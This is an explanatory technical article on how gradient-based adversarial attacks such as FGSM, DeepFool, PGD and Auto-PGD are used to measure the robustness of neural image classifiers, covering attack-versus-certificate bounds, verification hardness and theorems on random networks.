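# How well gradient-based adversarial attacks reveal the robustness of neural classifiers

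## What an attack can and cannot prove about a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural classifiers are accurate on ordinary inputs, but many give a wrong answer after a change too small for a person to notice. An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for such a change. The most common attacks follow a gradient, the list of rates at which some quantity changes with each input number. Researchers use attacks to measure robustness, which is how well a classifier keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that input, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it can't be, because the search may have missed a change that works. This asymmetry causes most of the difficulty in measuring robustness.

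### The terms of a robustness claim

A neural classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits; the classifier turns them into probabilities and answers with the class that scores highest. Write z_k(x) for the logit of class k on input x, and y for the true class. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit:

M(x) = z_y(x) − max z_k(x), with the maximum over all k other than y.

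The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit, so an attack on a correctly classified input is an attempt to move it across that boundary.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the name "adversarial example" to an input altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers usually measure the size of the alteration with a norm of the perturbation, which is the list of changes to the input numbers. The l1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, the l2 norm is their Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest single change. The choice of norm affects which changes count as slight. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with brightness between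 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.1, an l2 norm of 2.8 and an l1 norm of 78.4. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a value of 1 in all three norms.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the evaluation allows in the stated norm. The budget and the attacker's goal and knowledge make up the threat model. Most evaluations grant white-box access, meaning that the attacker may use the model's weights and gradients. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with Kerckhoffs' principle, a security rule that a system should stay safe even when its design is public. A classifier that is robust to an attacker who knows everything is also robust to one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers have little reason to respect an l-infinity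 limit, but argue that a classifier that fails under small, norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

### Two quantities, and how to get from one to the other

Evaluations estimate one of two things. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every change within a fixed budget. Minimum distortion, r(x), is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err on x; it is zero if the classifier is wrong already. Counting a tie as an error,

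robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs with r(x) > ε.

The minimum distortions of all test inputs determine the robust accuracy at every budget. A procedure that can determine whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed budget can also find an input's minimum distortion by binary search, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. For example, *Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), places the minimum distortion for one input to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance network between 0.025 and 0.05. A test at 0.0375 would halve that interval, and further tests could narrow it to whatever precision is needed.

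The two measures can still rank classifiers differently when averaged over inputs. Suppose every input to classifier A has a minimum distortion of 0.09, while half the inputs to classifier B have 0.02 and half have 0.20. B has the higher mean, 0.11, but at a budget of 0.05 its robust accuracy is only 50%, compared with 100% for A. At a budget of 0.1, A's robust accuracy drops to zero while B's stays at 50%, so neither mean distortion nor robust accuracy at a single budget fully shows how the two classifiers compare.

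### Success, failure and the gap between them

An input is not robust if at least one harmful perturbation exists, and a successful attack proves this by producing one. The result can be checked by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier once, whether the attack used a good gradient, a bad one or luck. However, the perturbation must stay inside the threat model. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence claimed to be robust up to an l2 norm of 1.5, and an attacker who responds with perturbations whose l-infinity norm is below 0.1. On an MNIST image, such a perturbation can have an l2 norm of nearly 2.8, so it may be informative about the classifier without refuting the claim.

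An input is robust only if the classifier's answer stays correct under every perturbation within the budget. There are infinitely many such perturbations, and a failed attack has tried only some of them. The search may have stopped early or started in a bad place. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues warned that gradient descent can stop in a local minimum where the classifier's answer is still correct.

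A poor search for errors can make a fragile classifier look robust, as an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues shows. They took a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its training images. The noise caused no errors, but perturbations crafted for the same network, with an average size of only 0.065 on the same scale, made it misclassify every image. More random sampling helps little when failures are rare. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, Carlini and colleagues put the chance of seeing a failure in a million trials at just under 0.1%.

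An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a success proves that an input is not robust, while a failure does not prove that it is. A stronger attack lowers the bound and brings it closer to the true value. A lower bound requires certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change alters the answer on a given input. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible outputs of a verifier, the program that searches for these proofs: a proof of robustness, a counterexample, or "inconclusive". The third is common because many verifiers save time by reasoning about a region larger than the set of outputs the network can produce. If that region contains no error, the input is robust. If it contains an error, the network may never produce it, so a failure to certify an input does not prove that the input is vulnerable.

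If an attack breaks 400 of 1,000 test images, counting any that the classifier gets wrong without any change, and a verifier certifies 350, the other 250 are undecided, because the attack failed on them and the verifier reached no conclusion. Robust accuracy is then at least 35%, the share certified, and at most 60%, the share that survived the attack. The two results give no reason to prefer any figure in between, including the midpoint. If a better attack broke 100 of the undecided images, the upper bound would fall to 50% and the lower bound would stay at 35%. A better verifier would raise the lower bound by certifying more images.

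Published gaps can be wider than this one. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports results for a Mamba-based text classifier tested against word substitutions. The attacks succeeded on about half the documents and the certificates proved none of them robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%. For some small digit classifiers, exact verification has closed the gap completely.

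The two bounds can also be used to check each other, since no image can be both broken and certified. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares them for its own models using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy at every budget. The reverse order would have meant an error in the verifier or the attack code. Comparing totals is a fairly weak test, though, because the totals can be in the right order even when the attack breaks a few images that the verifier certified. Only an image-by-image comparison would catch that.

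The same reasoning applies to minimum distortion, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. Any adversarial example that an attack finds is at least that far away, so its distance from the input is an upper bound. The largest radius that a verifier can certify is a lower bound.

### Why anyone settles for a search

We would not need these bounds if we could compute the minimum distortion exactly, but that is hard for large networks. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units are on (passing their values) and which are off (outputting zero), the network is a linear function and finding the nearest error is a routine calculation. But n units allow up to 2^n such patterns, which is too many to check one by one when n is large.

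Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within an l-infinity budget is a problem of this form. A fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none has been found in decades. The NP-completeness proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations (the literals) with "or".

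A newer construction, by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, makes the connection easy to follow. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them measure how far each literal exceeds 1/2, and the output counts each of these with weight 2/3. The fourth subtracts the amount by which the average of the three literals exceeds 1/3. If k literals are true, and k is at least 1, the clause contributes

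(2/3)(k/2) − (k/3 − 1/3) = 1/3.

If none is true, it contributes zero. Soltanalian proves that inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a larger output than their rounded versions, so the largest possible output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can hold at once.

To turn this into a robustness question, let the output be one logit of a two-class classifier, and let the other logit be a constant slightly below a third of the number of clauses. At the input with every coordinate at 1/2, the constant logit is larger, and every point of the box lies within an l-infinity distance of 1/2 from that input. An adversarial example within that distance exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

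Soltanalian shows that verifying such networks can stay hard even when small random changes disturb their carefully arranged weights. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005) on every weight, no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The theorem concerns the worst starting network, so it leaves open whether the networks people actually train are usually easier.

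Approximating the minimum distortion is also hard in the worst case. If a verifier certifies a radius r and the true minimum distortion is r₀, the ratio r₀/r measures how far the certificate falls short. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of at most 0.99 ln n for l1 distortion, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons this bound is about 9, but that figure is only indicative because the theorem describes growth with n. The paper's fast method came within a factor of two to three of the exact answer on small networks, which is compatible with the theorem and much more useful to a tester.

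Proving robustness can also take a long time, even for a small network. Katz and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and proving it robust around one point at a budget of 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. Later verifiers are far faster, but attacks still take much less computation. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) fooled an undefended network for full-sized photographs in a median of three gradient steps per image. For large classifiers, an attack is often the only practical measurement.

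### From the first attacks to the defences that failed

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on adversarial attacks to work on the security of simpler learning algorithms, before deep learning. People already had an obvious motive to evade spam filters and malware detectors. The 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues grew out of that work. It used gradient descent to lower a classifier's "malicious" score, pulled the input back whenever it moved beyond a maximum distance from the original, and easily evaded support vector machines and neural networks that screened PDF files.

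In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues found the effect in deep image classifiers. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They judged the exact solution too hard to compute, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. Many of these examples also fooled networks with different architectures or training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then reduced the search to a single gradient step, so that an attack needed little computation.

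Defences followed quickly, but most were later broken. Their designers had typically reported high robust accuracy after existing attacks failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become useless to an attacker but the adversarial examples still exist. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested thirteen more with attacks designed for each. By 2022, according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), only adversarial training and its variants had withstood repeated attack. Adversarial training trains a classifier on attacked versions of its own training inputs. In 2024, a new defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" also turned out to have very little robustness.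 *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) attributed the recurring problem mainly to designers testing their defences only with standard tools.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The same paper identified 211 varied defence papers with public code, but these numbers don't give a failure rate, since a defence may remain unbroken simply because no expert has spent a week on it. Some of that work no longer needs an expert. In the paper's conference version, a group of language-model agents broke 37% of the real-world defences in the test set.

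## One-step attacks that treat the classifier as linear

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the misclassified point nearest to an input. The attacks on neural networks that need the least computation use this formula even though the networks are not linear. They replace the classifier near the input with its linearisation, the linear function with the same value and gradient there, and move the input to where the linearisation predicts an error.

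### The nearest error of a linear margin

Take a two-class classifier with margin g(x) = w · x + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and w · x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Adding a perturbation δ changes the margin to g(x) + w · δ, so the attack reaches the decision boundary when w · δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the margin:

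|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q norm is called the dual of the p norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. Since the attack needs |w · δ| = |g(x)|, every successful perturbation satisfies

‖δ‖_p ≥ |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

For each of the three norms, some perturbation achieves equality, so the right-hand side is the minimum distortion. In l2, the best perturbation is parallel to w and so perpendicular to the boundary. In l-infinity, only the largest change counts, so the attacker changes every coordinate by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the margin. In l1, the sizes of the changes add up, so the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest weight in absolute value.

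With w = (3, −4) and g(x) = 2, the three answers are:

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of w | Distance | Best δ | w · δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, 0.32) | −0.72 − 1.28 = −2 |
| l-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−2/7, 2/7) | −6/7 − 8/7 = −2 |
| l1 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Each perturbation brings the margin from 2 to exactly 0.

For a neural network, the gradient of the margin at x replaces w, and |M(x)| / ‖∇M(x)‖_q estimates the minimum distortion. This estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the gradient may change between x and the boundary.

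### How small changes add up

Under an l-infinity budget ε, an attacker can lower a linear margin by ε‖w‖_1. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this equals εmn for n weights with average absolute size m, so the drop grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. For an image with 784 pixels and weights that all have size 0.05, a budget of 0.1 lowers the margin by 3.92. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the margin would typically move by only about 0.14. Knowing the signs of the weights therefore increases the effect by a factor of 28, the square root of 784.

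Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the same effect is the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks. Earlier researchers had attributed these examples to the networks' extreme non-linearity, but Goodfellow's group argued that the networks are too linear, because designers choose components, such as ReLUs, that behave almost linearly to make training easier. The hypothesis also explains why simple linear classifiers have adversarial examples, which the complexity of deep networks can't explain.

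*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) raises the main objection, which is that w · x can also grow with the number of inputs, in which case the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to it. Suppose we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with a block of four copies, each with the old weight. The attacker's effect quadruples, but so does w · x, and the l-infinity distance to the boundary stays the same (taking b to be zero). In the paper's tests, higher image resolution made no difference. The paper also describes classes of images on which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples, and it attributes adversarial examples to boundaries that tilt until they lie close to the data.

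But w · x grows this fast only if the weights line up with the input. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, note that for most inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, |w · x| is only about as large as ‖w‖_2. A step of length 1 along w changes the output by ‖w‖_2, so a perturbation roughly √d times shorter than the input is usually enough. For networks, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard architectures with freshly initialised weights, the l1 norm of the input gradient grows as √d. I think the objection is right that dimension alone doesn't create adversarial examples, but high dimension combined with weights unrelated to the input does.

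A different objection is that the network's linear function changes between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found this by tracing where the pattern of active ReLUs, which determines the linear function, changes along a straight line. The attack's direction also crossed more linear regions than a random direction did. The network is therefore not exactly linear along the attack's direction, but it can still be approximately linear if each crossing barely changes the gradient. The theorems on random networks discussed below need only approximate linearity.

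The linearity hypothesis is harder to reconcile with the success of iterative attacks, which take many gradient steps. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that their advantage over single-step attacks suggests local non-linearity. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) see no consensus on what causes adversarial examples, but suggest that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be a major cause. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition.

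### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear view, applies the l-infinity solution to the training loss. Let J(x, y) be that loss, which is high when the classifier gives the true class y a low probability. Near x,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇J(x, y) · δ,

where the gradient is with respect to the input. Each coordinate of δ contributes its own term to the product and may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The best choice is therefore to move every coordinate by the full ε, in the direction of its gradient entry:

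δ = ε sign(∇J(x, y)).

The linearised loss rises by ε‖∇J‖_1. The attack costs one gradient computation, plus one run of the classifier to check the result.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the budget exactly. The loss depends only on the margin and falls as the margin rises, so raising one as far as possible lowers the other as far as possible. With more classes this no longer holds, even if every logit is linear. Writing p_k for the probability that the classifier gives class k, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

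∇J = Σ p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y), summed over all k other than y.

This mixes the directions towards all the wrong classes, and the mixture need not point to the nearest boundary.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with a budget of 0.25. The error rate of a logistic regression model that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget is large, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits.

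The attack also made adversarial training computationally practical. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the maxout network on FGSM examples, its error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, iterative attacks later fooled networks trained this way.

FGSM is still useful for making large numbers of quick measurements. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, used it to get upper bounds on the distance from sampled points to the decision boundary. FGSM worked less well on networks trained long past their best test loss, because many gradients far from the boundary were zero and FGSM can't move a pixel whose gradient entry is zero.

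### DeepFool

FGSM needs a budget in advance and spends all of it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, instead tried to find the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Their algorithm repeats the linear calculation until the answer changes. If c is the classifier's answer on the original input, it works as follows:

1. At the current point, compute the gap a_k = z_c − z_k and the gradient difference v_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_c for every other class k.
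2. Estimate the distance to each pairwise boundary as a_k / ‖v_k‖_2, and pick the class with the smallest estimate.
3. Move the point by (a_k / ‖v_k‖_2²) v_k, which projects it onto that linearised boundary.
4. If the answer is still c, return to step 1 from the new point.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the input just past the boundary.

The class with the second-highest logit may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose class B's logit is 1 below c's and its gradient difference has norm 0.5, while class C's logit is 2 below c's and its gradient difference has norm 4. The estimated distances are 2 for B and 0.5 for C, so DeepFool moves towards C.

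A one-dimensional example shows why the final push is needed. Let the margin be g(x) = x² − 4, which puts the boundary at x = 2, and suppose the attack starts at x = 4. The linearised steps lead to 2.5, then 2.05, then about 2.0006, all short of the boundary. Multiplying the total movement of 1.9994 by 1.02 gives x ≈ 1.961, where the margin is about −0.16 and the classifier is wrong.

For other norms, the dual norm replaces the l2 norm in step 2, and the perturbation changes to match. The l-infinity perturbation is (a_k / ‖v_k‖_1) sign(v_k), the same solution as in the table above. DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the nearest error.

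Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the l2 size of each perturbation relative to that of the image. On GoogLeNet, a network for full-sized photographs, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.0019 and FGSM's averaged 0.047. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which was built for l-infinity and used a single budget per dataset, large enough to fool the classifier on 90% of the images. The optimiser-based attack of Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it also minimises l2 size. On a small convolutional network for digits, that attack averaged 0.25 and took more than four seconds per image, while DeepFool averaged 0.20 and took 110 milliseconds.

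They also found that on some datasets there were images for which FGSM could not fool the classifier, however large the budget. If the logits were linear and the gradient non-zero, a large enough step would always succeed.

### When a single step must succeed

These experiments don't show why such crude steps work so often, but a series of theorems explains it for networks with random weights. The theorems apply to a network with a single output f(x), whose sign gives the class, and an input with d coordinates and length √d.

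A random linear function shows the basic effect. If each weight is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/d and the input has length ‖x‖_2 = √d, then ‖w‖_2 is close to 1 and f(x) follows a standard normal distribution. The distance to the boundary, |f(x)| / ‖w‖_2, is therefore usually around 1, which is a fraction 1/√d of the input's length. This fraction is about 3.6% for a 784-pixel digit and 0.26% for a colour photograph with 150,528 numbers.

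The same argument works for a non-linear network if its output is not too large, its gradient is not too small, and the gradient barely changes over the distance the attack has to cover. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved a version with weaker assumptions for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed non-zero input x, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) changes the sign of the output within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, with probability approaching 1 as the input dimension d grows.

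The proof shows that few of the clearly active ReLUs switch off within this distance. Those that stay active keep the gradient's length above a constant, so following the gradient must eventually make the output cross zero. Gradient flow can follow the gradient even as its direction changes, which a single straight step cannot do.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step is enough to fool random two-layer networks, including ones much wider than the input. For smooth activation functions, the output and the length of the gradient are of constant order, and the second derivatives are at most about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. The gradient therefore changes by only about 1/√d over a step of length 1, so the linear prediction is nearly right. ReLU networks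 need a separate argument because their gradients are discontinuous. Bubeck and colleagues regard the result as theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The constants grow exponentially with depth. The paper also proves that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows polynomially with the input dimension can compute a nearly constant function, and an attack can barely change the output of such a function.

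Later work removed other restrictions. Montanari and Wu dropped the upper limit on width and allowed much more general activation functions, by proving that the network is approximately linear along the gradient rather than in every direction. For convolutional networks, which apply the same weights across an image, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist but did not show how to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d finds them with probability at least 95%. Their theorem assumes constant depth, limits on how the layer widths vary, and smooth activations, which excludes ReLUs.

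### From random weights to trained ones

All these theorems assume that the weights are drawn independently of a fixed input. Training breaks that independence because it fits the weights to the data. It can raise the output on typical inputs, shrink the gradient or make the gradient change faster, and any of these can make the argument fail.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that robust ReLU networks can exist even when training doesn't find them. For training inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal to one another, they built a two-layer network with one hidden unit per example, active only near that example. Changing this network's answer on any training input takes a perturbation of order √d, comparable to the length of the input. They then proved that gradient flow, if it fits the data, leads to a network whose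 answers can be changed by much smaller perturbations. With m examples, fairly balanced between the classes, a perturbation of order √(d/m) is enough, and the same perturbation works on every training example if its sign is flipped for one class.

The theorem applies only when the number of training examples is at most roughly the input dimension d divided by the largest inner product between two examples. But in experiments, the same perturbation changed almost all the labels even when the dataset was much larger than d.

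Some of the initial randomness can also remain after training. Each plain gradient update to a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so if the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the weights keep their random starting values in every direction orthogonal to it. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that trained two-layer networks have large gradients in those directions and that small perturbations there can fool them. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the networks more robust.

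*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) reports that the gradients of fully trained feedforward ReLU networks are nearly constant around each input. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, using images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away.

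The one-step theorem also holds for networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training (known as lazy training). *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks in which each hidden unit's weights move by at most a constant divided by √m, where m is now the number of hidden units. With high probability, every network in that neighbourhood has a robust accuracy of at most 10% at a budget of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so adversarial training can't exceed that accuracy unless it moves the weights further.

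The theorem has little bearing on networks of practical size, because it requires the width m to be between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). For a 784-pixel digit, the lower limit is about 8.8 million units and the upper limit is about 141 times an unspecified constant, so no width qualifies unless that constant exceeds about 63,000. In more informative experiments, Wang and colleagues found that perturbation budgets of order ‖x‖/√d fooled networks trained on real images, and that robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from their initial values.

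## Iterative attacks and their settings

One-step attacks can fail when the gradient changes before the input reaches the decision boundary. Iterative attacks take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point and repeat. They usually find more errors, but the tester must choose more settings: a step size, a number of steps, a starting point and a loss. A bad choice for any setting can make a fragile classifier look robust.

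### Projected gradient descent

The most popular iterative attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test classifiers and to generate examples for adversarial training. For an l-infinity budget ε around an image x, it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget. (Some versions start at x itself.)
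2. Compute the gradient of the loss J at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project onto the budget: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest value that is within ε.
5. Clip to valid pixels: replace any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1.
6. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

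Writing Π for the projection and clipping together, one pass through steps 2 to 5 is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α sign(∇J(x(t), y)) ].

The attack climbs the loss, so the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.

Step 3 is FGSM with α in place of ε. PGD therefore solves the same linear problem as FGSM, but in a small box around the current point, where the linearisation is more likely to be accurate. It then linearises again at the point it reaches. Suppose a pixel has brightness 250 on a scale of 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. Three upward steps from 250 would give 256, which is within the budget's limit of 258, but clipping holds the value at 255. If the steps go down instead, the projection stops the value at 242.

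For an l2 budget, the attack moves a distance α along the gradient, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. Clipping afterwards can't make the perturbation exceed the budget, because it only moves pixels back towards their original values.

### Step size and number of steps

The step size multiplied by the number of steps must at least equal the budget. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and a tester runs ten steps of 0.5/255 from the original image. Even if every step goes in the same direction, no pixel moves by more than 5/255, whereas FGSM would reach the edge of the budget in one step. The ten-step attack has therefore only searched a budget of 5/255, and the resulting accuracy is a valid but needlessly weak upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255.

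A random start makes this mistake harder to notice but doesn't fix it. If the most damaging change to some pixel is +8/255, ten steps of 0.5/255 can reach it only from a start of +3/255 or higher, which has a probability of 5/16. A pixel that starts at −8/255 gets no further than −3/255. An attack can move any pixel from any start to any allowed value only if the number of steps times the step size is at least 2ε.

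Steps that are too large cause a different failure. With α = 2ε, each step puts every pixel with a nonzero gradient at one edge of the budget or the other, so the search only visits corners. If the loss peaks when a pixel has changed by +3/255, the attack jumps back and forth over the peak. Any fixed step size can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that extremely small steps don't give better results either. An attack with a thousand steps may therefore be hardly stronger than one with fifty.

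More steps make an attack stronger, up to a point. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 to attack an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps of 2/255 and 45.8% under twenty.

### Restarts and targets

A tester can also run PGD from several random starts and count an image as robust only if every run fails. Different starts expose the search to different gradients, which matters when the loss surface is curved. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01, the results were:

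| Attack | Starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

The last attack computes 50 times as many gradients as the 40-step run from a single start, and lowers the bound by 3.9 percentage points.

When computation is limited, using more restarts leaves fewer steps for each. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, gave each attack 2,000 model evaluations per image and found that the division between steps and restarts made a considerable difference. The best division for plain PGD ranged from 20 steps and 100 restarts to 400 steps and 5 restarts, so there is no single division to recommend. They also replaced the current gradient with a weighted average of gradients from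 earlier, slightly randomised points, which smooths out small bumps in the loss. This raised success rates by 0.9% to 27.1%.

Mądry and colleagues used many more restarts for a few images, running PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The final points were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that attacks using only gradients would not find much better points than PGD does. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that repeated runs of the same search on the same loss reach similar values. All of those runs can miss better points, and later gradient-based attacks did much better than PGD on some networks.

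The attacker's goal is another setting. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen class. Even when any error counts, testers often run targeted attacks on several wrong classes in turn and keep whichever attempt succeeds. They do this because an untargeted search tends to move toward the wrong class that looks most promising at the start, and the nearest error may be in a different class.

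Croce and Hein compared an untargeted attack with five random starts against a targeted version run once against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On photographs, the targeted version gave a lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The difference was usually one to three percentage points, but for one defence accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually lowered accuracy more. The comparison is slightly uneven because the targeted version had nine runs and the untargeted one had five.

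### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the tester has to choose only the number of iterations. The first step size is 2ε, large enough to cross the whole range of allowed perturbations. The attack checks its progress at fixed iterations, which get closer together during the run, and halves the step size if progress has stalled. In a run of 100 iterations, the checks fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

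At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss; or
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best point found so far. At the first checkpoint, for example, it keeps the step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss and the best loss has improved. If the step size is halved at every checkpoint, it is ε/64 after iteration 93. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous move, so that the large early steps don't reverse direction too abruptly.

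The schedule depends on the total number of iterations. When the total is larger, the attack explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly but ends higher. Stopping a 1,000-iteration run after 100 iterations is therefore not the same as running the 100-iteration attack.

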